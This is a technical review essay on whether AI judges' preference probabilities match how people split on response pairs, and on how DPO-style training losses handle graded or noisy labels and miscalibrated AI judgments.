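When an AI judge answers without reasoning first, sampling its answer repeatedly at a temperature of 1 only gives a noisy estimate of the token probability, so it makes sense mainly when the token probabilities are unavailable. If the judge reasons before answering, each sample contains a new argument, and averaging the answers recovers uncertainty that is not visible in a single sample.

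The evidence is mixed on whether averaging makes judges better. In *Constitutional AI*, averaging over five reasoning texts slightly raised accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that averaging over several sampled texts reduced agreement with human annotators. This may be because their baseline used the judge's most likely text, while sampling also brings in weaker arguments. Both results concern which response the judge favours, and averaging could improve the probabilities even if it makes a few more verdicts wrong.

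### Judges trained to reason

The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 write long chains of reasoning by default. Wang and colleagues tested brief explanations requested from ordinary chat models, so their figures don't show how much a long chain narrows the distribution over verdicts. But the same mechanism applies whenever the model settles on an answer in its reasoning before writing the verdict. The probability of the verdict token then shows how firmly the verdict follows from that one chain, and is little evidence of whether another chain would have led to the same verdict.

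Token probabilities may also be unavailable. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute them, but when a model runs on a provider's servers, the provider decides whether to return them. That decision can differ between models and change with a new release. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that many widely used models did not return them, but Wang and colleagues could read them from GPT-4o in 2025.

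Even when a provider returns the probabilities for a reasoning model's final answer, those probabilities have the limitation just described. Sampling whole runs avoids it and needs no access to token probabilities, but a standard error of 0.1 at a probability of 0.7 requires 21 chains of reasoning per pair. A stated percentage requires only one chain, but the model gives it at the end of that chain, so it may only restate the conclusion reached there.

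## Do AI judges' probabilities match the split among people?

To find out whether a judge's 0.7 means that 70 percent of people prefer response A, a researcher has to collect votes on the same pairs. Few studies have done this with human votes on preference pairs. In most comparisons of models with people, the models were too certain and were poor at identifying the items that divide people. Training a judge to predict the split seems to help, but the best evidence for this uses votes from another AI model.

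### Training a judge to report a split

Li and colleagues compared the widest range of methods. They tested two judges, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. The prompts came from JudgeLM, a collection of instructions with responses from 11 open models.

They first got probabilities from the untrained models in four ways: the token probabilities of "A" and "B", a stated probability, a stated probability after written reasoning, and the share of 10 or 30 sampled chains of reasoning that favoured a response. They then tried temperature scaling and two other corrections to the token probabilities. Contextual calibration measures how much the judge leans toward "A" or "B" on an empty input such as "N/A" and removes that leaning. Batch calibration removes the judge's average leaning over the test pairs.

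Finally, they trained the judges to write a probability. In supervised tuning, the judge learned to reproduce the vote share on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. In reinforcement learning, it wrote a probability for each of 50,000 pairs and received a reward based on a single vote. The Brier reward is 1 − (q − v)², where q is the reported probability of A, and v is 1 if the vote went to A and 0 otherwise. An answer without a readable number gets 0. Because the Brier score is proper, the average reward is highest when q equals p, the fraction of the population that prefers A. The judge can therefore learn to report the split from single votes, without vote shares. For p = 0.7, always reporting 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.79, while alternating between 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.75, so training also favours a judge that reaches the same number whatever arguments it writes first. The log reward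 is the negated log score and has the same optimum, apart from clipping very close to 0 and 1.

These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Squared error against the vote share | ECE against the majority label | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 81% |
| 30 sampled chains | 0.122 | 0.137 | 79% |
| Stated confidence | 0.126 | 0.118 | 78% |
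| Stated confidence after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 79% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 81% |
| Contextual calibration | 0.138 | 0.160 | 78% |
| Batch calibration | 0.115 | 0.126 | 81% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87% |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 85% |

Only the squared error tests whether a judge reports the split, because Li and colleagues computed ECE against majority labels and left out ties.

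Sampling noise in the ten votes, p(1 − p)/10 per pair, accounts for at most 0.025 of each squared error. With that noise subtracted, the Brier-trained judge's typical error is still 0.23 to 0.28, compared with 0.30 to 0.34 for the raw token probabilities. A vote share from four people has a standard error of 0.23 when p is 0.7, so even the best judge here was no more precise than a very small panel.

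Temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, achieved most of the improvement. Supervised tuning on ten-vote shares did worse than temperature scaling on Gemma and only slightly better on Qwen (a squared error of 0.114 against 0.117). Part of the reason may be that its loss treats the judge's output as text. If the correct answer is "0.7", the loss doesn't distinguish between a judge that tends to write "0.6" and one that tends to write "0.1". Brier training gives a higher reward for numbers closer to the correct answer, and on Qwen it reduced the squared error to 0.089, from 0.178 for raw token probabilities.

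Brier training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. Qwen's token probabilities favoured the same response in both orders on 65 percent of pairs, and the trained judge did so on 90 percent. Temperature scaling left the figure at 65 percent. It reduced the average difference between the two orders' probabilities from 0.34 to 0.20, but only because it pulls every probability toward one half.

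### Votes cast by another model

The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing seven personas, including a safety advocate and a "concision champion". The "everyday user" had four times the weight of each of the others. The researchers chose these proportions, so the splits don't represent any population of people. Because the training and test votes both came from Gemini, a trained judge could reduce its error just by learning which responses Gemini tends to vote for. Agreement with the majority rose from 81 to 87 percent, which suggests that some of this happened.

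Li and colleagues did use human votes in two further tests. One used PandaLM, which has 1,000 pairs, each judged by three experts. The Brier-trained Gemma agreed with the experts' majority on 73 percent of the pairs, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4. The researchers scored only this agreement, which doesn't test the probabilities. With three votes per pair, they could also have estimated a judge's squared error against the human splits by subtracting the sampling noise.

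The other test used 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous responses. People preferred the older of two Gemma models 43 percent of the time, and the closest tuned judge predicted 37 percent. This checks only the average over all prompts, not the probability for any single pair.

Li and colleagues also conclude that, with a budget of 50,000 votes, one vote on each of 50,000 pairs is better than ten votes on each of 5,000. Their main comparison can't establish this, because they used the single-vote pairs for reinforcement learning and the ten-vote pairs for supervised tuning. The better result could come from the larger variety of pairs, the reward, or both.

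A smaller experiment partly separates the two. The researchers trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 ten-vote pairs, and it still did worse than with 50,000 single votes. That supports the case for variety, but they tested only one model, and unless they made more passes through the smaller dataset, the judge also got a tenth as much training. Extra votes also add less information when voters mostly agree, and seven personas of one model may agree more often than ten people would.

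### Pairs on which people disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge on pairs of responses that several people had voted on. Their prompt came from Arena-Hard, an automated test of chat models, and allowed the judge to call a tie. They counted how often the judge named a winner.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
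| Annotators diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Each response had someone who significantly preferred it | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner less often when people found the responses equally good. When people strongly disagreed about which was better, it named a winner about as often as when they agreed. Its choices apparently reflected how different the responses were, but not that people would value the difference differently.

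A judge can be right to name a winner on a pair that divides people. If 60 percent of people prefer A, a judge that must pick a verdict should pick A, and its probability for A might still have been 0.6. Zhang and colleagues recorded only the verdicts. Wang and colleagues found near-certainty in GPT-4o's token probabilities, though on other pairs, so it is doubtful that the judges' probabilities in Zhang's study would have matched the split much better.

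On divided pairs where one response complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. When both refused, it usually preferred the one that also proposed a solution. A reward model trained on these labels would learn one side of the disagreement as if it were the general preference.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found little overlap between the pairs of responses that were ambiguous for people and those that were ambiguous for models. Thirty-three students labelled 720 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, two students to a pair, on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". To get a model's score for a pair, the researchers compared how probable each response was as a continuation of the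 conversation and converted the difference to the same scale. A pair counted as ambiguous if the two students' labels, or two models' scores, were at least three points apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous pairs was below 0.07, and the correlation between the sizes of the students' and models' disagreements was about 0.1.

That is close to what chance would produce. About 13 percent of the pairs were ambiguous for the students, so if two models disagreed on a random 5 percent, the overlap would be 0.07. But a high overlap was hard to reach, because two votes can't reliably identify a contested pair. When the same students rated each response separately instead of comparing the two, the overlap with their own earlier ambiguous pairs was only 0.25. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, and the probability a model assigns to a response is not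 the same as a judge's probability that the response is better. In a second experiment, the researchers asked models how difficult each item was to judge, and the answers did not correlate with human disagreement either.

### Better-measured disagreement on other tasks

Some datasets with other kinds of labels have many more votes per item, which allows more precise tests. Lail asked GPT-5.6-terra to predict how 100 annotators had split on each item in ChaosNLI. The predictions had an average total variation distance of 0.23 from people's votes, whereas two random halves of the annotators were only 0.08 apart. The model's stated confidence in its predictions averaged 90 out of 100 and was nearly unrelated to its error.

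Lail's statistical model gave each prediction about as much weight as five human votes. A developer can use such a weight to combine a judge's probability with the votes of a few annotators. If the judge gives A a probability of q and k of m annotators choose A, the combined estimate is (5q + k)/(5 + m). For example, if the judge's probability is 0.9 and two of four annotators choose A, the estimate is 0.72. The weight of five comes from short inference questions, so a developer would have to fit it again for preference pairs.

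Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, each already labelled by three to five people. They sampled every model 40 times per comment and compared the entropy of its answers with that of the people's labels. The rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24 for all four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the same dataset, reached 0.47. Entropy estimated from so few people is noisy, which lowers every correlation, and RoBERTa may have seen some of the comments in training. The gap is still large enough to suggest that examples of human labels matter more than model size.

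How closely the models matched people also depended on the emotion. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the share of people who chose a label was 0.68 for gratitude, which people often express with the word "thanks", and 0.15 for approval, which usually has to be inferred from context. Preference judges might likewise give better estimates when people disagree over something visible in the text, such as length, than when the disagreement depends on what readers know or value, but nobody seems to have tested this.

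*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), in which 13 models labelled texts from earlier studies, provides more favourable evidence. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' average agreement with a person whose label the researchers had set aside fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. So models and people differ mostly where people differ among themselves. But this does not show that the models' probabilities reflect the split among people, because a model that gave the majority label for every text with complete certainty would also often disagree with a single person wherever people split.

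*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses a more direct measure, the variance correlation, which correlates q(1 − q) for the model with p(1 − p) for people across items. It is high when the model is least certain about the items that divide people most. It should be used with a second measure because, like entropy, it doesn't distinguish 0.3 from 0.7, and because it can be high even when the model greatly underestimates every disagreement.

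Written reasoning has had mixed effects on how well models predict the split among people. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that RLHF-trained models predicted disagreement better with simple step-by-step reasoning, while long chains of reasoning mostly determined the final answer and did little to improve the predicted distribution. The result for long chains fits the earlier finding that a judge's probability moves close to 0 or 1 once it has argued for one response.

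### A newer judge on preference pairs

The most encouraging result on preference pairs comes from *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026). GPT-6-luna read a description of a student and estimated how likely that student was to prefer each of two answers. Two of the researchers made the same comparisons. The judge gave its favourite a probability of 0.8 or more in 63 percent of comparisons, and in those the researchers chose the same answer 81 percent of the time. The judge was overconfident when it gave its favourite a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Those probabilities averaged 0.80, but the researchers chose its favourite 66 percent of the time.

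The researchers agreed with each other more often as the judge's confidence rose, from 55 percent of the time on the comparisons where its confidence was lowest to 82 percent where it was highest. If each person independently chose the judge's preferred option with the probability the judge gave, these figures would be 52 and 82 percent. We would expect this pattern from a judge whose uncertainty tracks human disagreement, but the judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed no sign of it.

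The evidence is limited, though. The two researchers agreed on 142 comparisons, which implies a total of roughly 170 to 260, so each range of probabilities contains few comparisons. Both researchers were also guessing what a described student would like, so their disagreements reflect different readings of a profile. Ordinary annotators disagree because they want different things, which may be harder for an AI judge to predict.

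### What one constant can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling works when a judge is overconfident by the same factor on every pair. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) applied the same idea to judges that score each response. It multiplied the difference between two responses' scores by one constant, fitted to human votes excluding ties, and used the logistic function to turn the result into a probability. For the best judge, Qwen3-32B, these probabilities closely matched how often people voted for the higher-scored response.

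The constant can't change the order in which the judge ranks pairs from most to least contested. Suppose that 90 percent of people prefer A in one pair and 60 percent do in another. Two judges give A these probabilities before and after each is corrected with its best constant:

| | People | Judge 1, before | Judge 1, after | Judge 2, before | Judge 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair | 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
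| Contested pair | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 0.67 |

Judge 1's log-odds are 2.5 times too large on both pairs, so dividing them by 2.5 makes both probabilities correct. Judge 2 reports the same two probabilities but swaps them between the pairs. Dividing its log-odds by about 7.9 minimizes its log loss and pulls both probabilities toward one half, but the contested pair still gets the higher probability. The corrected labels imply reward gaps of 0.13 for the clear pair and 0.70 for the contested pair, whereas the true splits imply 2.20 and 0.41. Reporting 0.75 for both pairs would have given a smaller squared error than the corrected labels.

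On the emotion labels, temperature scaling barely brought GPT-5.4-mini's answers closer to people's. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1, fell from 0.558 to 0.546. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve of any shape for each emotion, reduced it to 0.491, still well above RoBERTa's 0.299. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that correcting a model's answers afterwards recovers only part of what a model can learn from human labels.

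More flexible corrections have a similar limit. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which fits judges to human vote distributions on 14 benchmarks, compares its approach with a method in which a small neural network sets a separate temperature for each item from the judge's scores. Such a method can in principle reorder pairs, but it gives pairs with the same scores the same probability, even if people are split on only one of them. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the text of the responses or a second judge. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that calibrating a whole panel of judges usually gave better probabilities than first removing the less accurate ones, because even a weak judge's disagreement with the others can be informative.

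The constant also depends on the labels used to fit it, as in Tao and colleagues' experiments. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared constants fitted to hard labels with constants fitted to people's full distributions, for nine combinations of model and dataset covering images and inference questions. The constants fitted to hard labels had worse Brier scores against people's distributions in all nine, by 0.002 to 0.134. Dogah fitted the other constants to half of the test data, but this gives them little unfair advantage because each fit sets only one number.

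### How many human votes a calibration set needs

A few hundred votes, one per pair, are enough to fit one constant. Suppose a judge reports 0.95 on each of 300 pairs and the right constant is 2.5. The fitted constant has a standard error of about 0.3, and the corrected probability, 0.76, has a standard error of about 0.02.

Checking the result at each level of confidence takes more votes. Near a probability of 0.7, a standard error of 0.05 requires 84 votes, so a reliability curve with ten such points needs around 800. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would raise the total to more than 5,000.

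Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a smaller number for the simpler task of estimating what share of responses are correct when the judge makes mistakes. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled responses are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. But the judge in that example accepts 30 percent of the responses, the same rate at which it accepts wrong ones, so the estimated share of correct responses is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepted 50 percent, their variance formula would require nearly 900 labelled responses. They also assume that people agree on which responses are correct.

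To measure how far a judge is from the split on individual pairs, a developer needs at least two independent votes on each pair and the correction for sampling noise described earlier. Neither a constant nor a reliability curve shows this distance. For a judge that reports 0.9 where the true share is 0.7, the corrected squared errors from two votes average 0.04 with a standard deviation of about 0.25. About 600 pairs, or 1,200 votes, would therefore measure the judge's squared error with a standard error of 0.01. MultiPref has four votes on each of about 10,000 pairs, so with a rule for handling ties, a developer could run this test on any current judge without collecting new votes. The result would apply to MultiPref's annotators and prompts. To test a judge for other users or other kinds of requests, a developer would need votes from those users or on those requests.

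## How do training losses use graded labels, and what does miscalibration do to them?

Depending on the loss, a graded label sets either the target probability for the model or only how strongly training pushes on a pair. A miscalibrated label does much more harm when it sets the target.

### Four losses and their gradients

In DPO and its variants, training moves one quantity for each pair, the scaled reward gap

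h = β [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))].

Here π(A) is the probability of response A under the model in training, π₀(A) is its probability under the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. The gap starts at zero, and the model's implied preference probability is σ(h). Each training step moves the parameters in the direction w[∇ ln π(A) − ∇ ln π(B)], so a positive gradient weight w makes A more probable relative to B, and a negative one does the reverse. Writing p for the label, the losses are:

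| Loss | Formula | Gradient weight w | Gap at the minimum for p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (hard label for A) | −ln σ(h) | 1 − σ(h) | no finite value |
| Conservative DPO | −p ln σ(h) − (1 − p) ln σ(−h) | p − σ(h) | 0.85 |
| Soft IPO | (h − (p − ½))² / β² | 2(p − ½ − h) / β² | 0.20 |
| Geometric DPO | −ln σ((2p − 1)h) | (2p − 1) σ(−(2p − 1)h) | no finite value |

Conservative DPO is the cross-entropy loss of a reward model with h in place of the reward gap.

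Identity preference optimization (IPO), introduced by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, maximizes the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative, whereas DPO in effect maximizes the log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so even a hard label leads only to a gap h of 0.5. Averaging the hard loss over votes gives the soft loss, because p(h − ½)² + (1 − p)(h + ½)² equals (h − (p − ½))² plus a constant. As with cross-entropy, a developer can therefore train on either the separate votes or the vote share p.

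*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* starts from the likelihoods. It replaces the winner's likelihood π(A) with the weighted geometric mean π(A)^p π(B)^(1−p), and the loser's with π(A)^(1−p) π(B)^p. In the difference of their logarithms, the exponents combine into a single factor:

[p ln π(A) + (1 − p) ln π(B)] − [(1 − p) ln π(A) + p ln π(B)] = (2p − 1)[ln π(A) − ln π(B)].

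The factor 2p − 1 is 1 for a hard label and 0 for an even split. The derivation drops the constants that would make the geometric means proper probabilities, so it motivates the loss but doesn't prove that the loss estimates any particular quantity.

In all four losses, the implied preference σ(h) is not how often the model writes A. Suppose the starting model finds A and B equally probable and β is 0.1. With a label of 0.7, conservative DPO reaches its minimum when A is about 4,800 times as probable as B, since (0.7/0.3)^10 ≈ 4,800. Soft IPO with the same label reaches its minimum at a ratio of about 7.

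### A target to reach, or a weight on the push

With a label of 0.7, conservative and geometric DPO begin identically and then part ways:

| Scaled gap h | DPO, hard label | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.07 |

At a gap of 2, the model's probability for A is 0.88. This is above the label, so conservative DPO narrows the gap, while geometric DPO keeps widening it. Reward-model cross-entropy and soft IPO also narrow the gap, although soft IPO stops at a smaller one. These three losses use the label as a target, so any error in it becomes an error in the gap. Geometric DPO uses the label as a weight, so if the labels were all somewhat too high but still ranked the pairs correctly from contested to clear, training would still push hardest on the clear pairs at the start.

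That advantage lasts only while the gaps are small. At a gap of 4, geometric DPO weights a pair labelled 0.7 nearly four times as heavily as one with a hard label. If training went on until most gaps were large, the gaps on contested pairs would keep growing after those on clear pairs had almost stopped, and could become larger. So if training ends early enough, geometric DPO needs only labels that rank pairs sensibly by clarity, whereas conservative DPO needs calibrated probabilities.

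Geometric DPO also doesn't recover the true preference probability by averaging over many noisy vote shares. If 70 percent of people prefer A on many similar pairs, and each pair gets four votes, conservative DPO trained on the vote shares settles at the correct gap of 0.85. Geometric DPO settles at about 3.4, a probability of 0.97, because the pairs where most voters happened to choose B lose most of their influence once the model is confident in A. These gaps may still produce a good chat model, but they aren't estimates of how people would vote.

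The two losses differ most in how they treat a label of 0.5. Conservative DPO moves the rewards of the two responses together, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* calls an unnecessary update, while geometric DPO ignores the pair. If a hundred annotators split evenly between two letters to a landlord, the label measures their preferences, and moving the rewards together is right. Ignoring the pair is better when an AI judge reported 0.5 because it couldn't tell whether a tenancy rule exists, since that label contains no information about people's preferences.

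### When every log-odds is too large by the same factor

In the simplest kind of miscalibration, a judge's log-odds are all too large by the same factor, say 2.5. A pair that splits people 70 to 30 then gets a label of 0.89, and a reward model trained on that label learns a reward gap of 2.12 instead of the correct 0.85. Every other gap grows by the same factor.

A developer can undo this without touching the labels. For a given reward r, the best policy under the usual penalty is

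π(A) ∝ π₀(A) exp(r(A)/β),

so only the ratio of reward to penalty matters. Multiplying β by 2.5 gives exactly the policy that calibrated labels would have given. The same holds for conservative DPO, in which the log-probability ratio at the minimum is the label's log-odds divided by β. Developers usually tune β on the quality of the finished model, and in doing so they may correct this kind of overconfidence without noticing it.

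The scale is sometimes an explicit setting. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) used σ(γm) as the soft label for reward models and for DPO, where m is the difference between two responses' ratings. With γ = 0.3, a difference of 3 points becomes 0.71 and a difference of 9 points becomes 0.94. They chose γ by validation accuracy, which depends only on which response gets the higher score. This can find a γ that trains well, but it gives little reason to think that 0.71 matches any real-world rate. In DPO, γ and β also have partly overlapping effects, because the ratio at the minimum is γm/β.

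Retuning β is an exact remedy only if the model can fit each label separately. If it can't tell a pair labelled 0.9 from one labelled 0.5, it learns their average, 0.7, which gives a gap of 0.85. Doubling the log-odds changes the labels to 0.988 and 0.5, but the gap rises only to 1.07. In soft IPO the remedy fails even with a perfect fit, because the gap depends on the probability and not its log-odds. Doubling the log-odds raises the gap by 72 percent for a label of 0.7 but by only 10 percent for a label of 0.95. In geometric DPO, the doubling keeps pairs in the same order by size of update but makes the relative difference between updates smaller. At a gap of zero, the update for a pair labelled 0.95 is 2.25 times as large as for one labelled 0.7 before the doubling, and 1.44 times as large after it.

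This scaling is also relevant to an argument for geometric DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* simulated a choice among 100 actions whose reward rises steadily from one end to the other, with training data clustered around the 20th and the 70th. Conservative DPO learned the preferences accurately, but its policy's most probable action was in a low-reward region because training data was clustered there. Ordinary and geometric DPO moved the policy to high-reward actions. The researchers call conservative DPO's result a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text, since greedy decoding always outputs the most probable option.

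But the simulation computed each policy with the penalty fixed at β = 1. A model that has learned the right rewards will also favour the best actions once β is small enough, so exaggerated rewards had the same effect as a weaker penalty. In the language-model experiments, the best β was 0.3 for geometric DPO and 0.1 for DPO. This also suggests that the loss and the penalty strength can't be judged separately.

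### When the error depends on what differs between the responses

No single β can correct a judge that is overconfident about some qualities but not others. Suppose 82 percent of people prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one of the same tone, a reward gap of 1.5, and 73 percent prefer a friendly answer to a blunt one of the same accuracy, a gap of 1. If the rewards for accuracy and friendliness add up, an accurate but blunt answer should beat a friendly but inaccurate one by 0.5, and 62 percent of people should choose it.

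Suppose now that an AI judge is calibrated on accuracy but reports 0.95 for friendliness, a gap of 3. The judge favours the majority's choice in both kinds of comparison, so testing its agreement with the majority would not reveal the error. But a reward model trained on its labels puts the friendly, inaccurate answer ahead by 1.5. Adjusting β changes the size of that lead but never reverses it. Geometric DPO has the same problem, because the judge's labels now make friendliness the clearer of the two preferences.

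A judge's bias toward length can distort the reward model in a similar way. If the judge adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds for each 100 extra words, the reward model learns to score length itself, and an answer 300 words longer gains 1.5. That cancels the whole advantage of accuracy in the example above.

An error that depends only on the prompt's topic can still affect other topics, because one reward model usually learns from all of them. If a judge is three times too sure about code and calibrated on poems, it still ranks the responses to each prompt correctly. Its overconfidence acts like a weaker penalty on code, so the model moves further from its starting point there. But if coding pairs differ mostly in correctness and poems mostly in style, the inflated labels for code can also raise the value of correctness wherever the reward model detects it. A reliability curve that pools all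 pairs therefore isn't enough. A developer who cares about a trade-off needs labels that are calibrated separately on the comparisons that determine each side of it.

### Human hard labels beside clamped AI labels

Mixing sources creates this problem even if each source is consistent. Suppose a reward model is trained on the human comparisons of helpfulness in *Constitutional AI*, used as hard labels, and on the AI labels for harmlessness, clamped to between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose also that people choose the more helpful response 90 percent of the time, and that the judge's reasoning favours the more harmless response equally often. Over many similar pairs, the model learns a reward gap of 2.20 for helpfulness but only 0.32 for harmlessness. When a helpful, harmful answer competes with a harmless, unhelpful one, the two qualities should balance, but the model gives the harmful answer a 0.87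 probability of being preferred.

Adding more AI labels or multiplying the loss on the AI pairs by a constant wouldn't change this, because the gap at the minimum depends on the labels' values, not on their number or weight. The number of labels does matter when the sources disagree about the same kind of pair. A hard label of 1 is 0.5 away from an even split and a clamped label of 0.4 is only 0.1 away, so five clamped labels cancel one hard label. Geometric DPO gives the same five-to-one ratio when the gap is zero.

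When hard and soft labels are combined, standard training weights each source in proportion to how extreme its labels are, so the source with the more extreme labels dominates whether or not it is more reliable. *RE-PO*, a method for training on unreliable feedback, criticizes standard training for treating all labels as equally reliable despite varying expertise, inconsistent instructions and low effort, but that description doesn't fit a mix of hard and soft labels. The direct remedy is to calibrate every source against the same event, such as a fresh vote from the intended users, before combining them. For hard labels, this means replacing each 1 with a measured rate of agreement, with the loss of contrast described earlier for labels fitted to other people's votes.

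A developer may want harmlessness to count for more or less than people's votes imply. Setting that weight openly, for instance by training two reward models and choosing the coefficients of their sum, is better than letting a clamping range determine it.

### What each correction assumes about flipped labels

Some methods soften hard labels without using any information about the individual pair. Uniform label smoothing replaces every 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε. Conservative DPO is often used this way, with ε as a guess at the fraction of labels that are wrong. The loss formula is the same as for soft labels, but ε is the same for every pair, so training aims for the same reward gap whether annotators were unanimous or divided.

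Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, begin from the same guess and arrive at nearly the opposite correction. They assume that each clean preference is flipped with a known probability ε below one half, whatever the pair. If ℓ(1) is the DPO loss for the recorded label and ℓ(0) the loss for its reverse, their loss is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(1) − ε ℓ(0)] / (1 − 2ε).

The noise-corrected loss, averaged over the flips, equals the loss on clean labels. It replaces a recorded 1 with a target of (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.125 for ε = 0.1, and a recorded 0 with −0.125. These targets lie outside the range from 0 to 1, whereas smoothing moves labels toward one half. At every gap, smoothing subtracts ε from DPO's gradient weight, and noise correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε).

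A third method leaves the labels unchanged and includes the probability ε of a flipped label in the model's prediction, which gives the loss −ln[(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)]. Christiano and colleagues used a loss of this kind, with ε = 0.05, to allow for random answers.

Suppose that 90 percent of clean preferences in a group of similar pairs go to A, and that a tenth of all labels are then flipped. The recorded labels favour A 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the four methods settle here:

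| Method, with ε = 0.1 | Learned probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the recorded labels | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Flips added to the prediction | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Label flips already shrink the gap, and smoothing shrinks it again. Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that adding flips to the prediction gives a biased estimate of the clean loss. But the average of the resulting loss is still lowest at the clean probability, which is what matters with plenty of data.

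With noise correction, the weight on a single pair never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so training widens the gap at a steady rate however large it is, and the loss falls without limit. The correction relies on flipped labels on similar pairs to counteract this, but they may not do so if the language model is large enough to memorize individual pairs. The correction also needs more data. By the researchers' bound, it requires about 1.6 times as many labels as clean data would at a flip rate of 10 percent, and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

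In their test on film reviews, they kept only pairs whose true rewards differed clearly and then flipped 40 percent of the labels. Noise-corrected DPO kept its mean reward at 0.99, while ordinary DPO fell to 0.88 and the smoothed version to 0.83. Every flip in this test was an error by construction, and noise-corrected DPO used the correct ε. Smoothing helped when they trained a separate reward model (0.87 against 0.78 without it), so its effect depends on the rest of the procedure.

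Real preference data don't reveal ε. Recorded labels that favour A 82 percent of the time could come from a 90 percent majority and careless annotators, or from careful annotators who really are split 82 to 18. The methods assume different things about the remaining 18 percent:

| Method | Assumption about labels against the majority |
|---|---|
| Soft label from a vote share | They are genuine preferences and belong in the target |
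| Uniform label smoothing | Each pair has a right answer, and every label has the same chance of missing it |
| Noise-corrected DPO | Some are genuine and some are flips, and the chance of a flip is the same on every pair |
| Pair-dependent correction | Some pairs attract more flips than others, and a model can estimate which |

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) belongs in the last row. It corrects the DPO loss with a flip probability estimated for each pair, because mistakes are more common in some comparisons than in others. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each recorded label a reliability weight and gives the remaining weight to the reversed label. In a test with known flips, it flagged about 30 percent of the flipped labels and 11 to 13 percent of the unflipped ones. At a flip rate of 10 percent, only about one in five flagged labels was actually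 flipped. The method looks for labels that conflict with the language model's own reward gaps, and both errors and sincere minority votes do.

Corrections that assume every label is equally likely to be wrong can fall short even when that assumption holds. *CompassDPO* (2026), which limits how much doubtful pairs can influence a training step, flipped up to 30 percent of the labels in a safety dataset at random. Smoothing and noise correction reduced the damage, but performance still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. Memorized pairs could explain the drop, since uniform flips rule out a wrong assumption about which pairs attract errors.

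### Newer losses that take graded labels

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 accept a soft label and allow for error in it. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, let the true probability lie anywhere within a set distance of the label p and train against the worst case. The worst case has a simple form. The target becomes

p − √(ρ p(1 − p)) if the model currently favours A, and p + √(ρ p(1 − p)) if it favours B,

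where ρ sets how much error to allow, and values beyond 0 or 1 are cut off. With ρ = 0.04 and a label of 0.7, the target is 0.61 while the model favours A, so training settles at a gap of 0.44 in place of 0.85. Any label between about 0.40 and 0.60 leads to a gap of zero, because the target always lies on the side the model doesn't favour. Most AI labels clamped to 0.4 or 0.6 would contribute almost nothing at this setting.

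The allowance has the same form as the standard error of a vote share, √(p(1 − p)/m), so ρ = 0.04 corresponds to one standard error with 25 votes. ρ could therefore be set from the number of votes. But a label of exactly 0 or 1 gets no allowance, even though four votes out of four are weak evidence that all annotators would agree. The researchers suggest smoothing such labels first.

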